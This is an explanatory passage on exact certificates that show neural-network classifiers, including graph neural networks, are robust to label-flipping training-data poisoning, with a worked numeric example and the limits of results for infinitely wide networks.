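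With a squared loss, the trained network's output on a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, much as in label propagation. Suppose the output is 0.6, and the three labels that support it most contribute 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the first lowers the output by 0.4, to 0.2. Flipping the second lowers it to −0.1, which changes the predicted class. No single flip can change the class, so the prediction is robust to one flip but not to two. For two classes, the optimal attack flips the labels with the largest supporting contributions.

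LabelCert, an earlier method by Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), uses the same idea with a different loss to certify graph neural networks. These networks classify items such as linked web pages, using the features of each item and its neighbours. With that loss, an infinitely wide network is equivalent to a support vector machine, so the mixed-integer program can describe the machine's final solution without the training steps. Solving the program is still NP-hard in the worst case, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it as practical only for a few hundred training points. Their version takes polynomial time under certain conditions, which allows exact certificates on CIFAR-10.

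Both methods are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A finite network's kernel depends on its random starting weights and changes as its features adapt to the data, so the formula only approximates the trained network. A label-flipping attack that the certificate rules out for the infinite network could in principle still work on a finite one.
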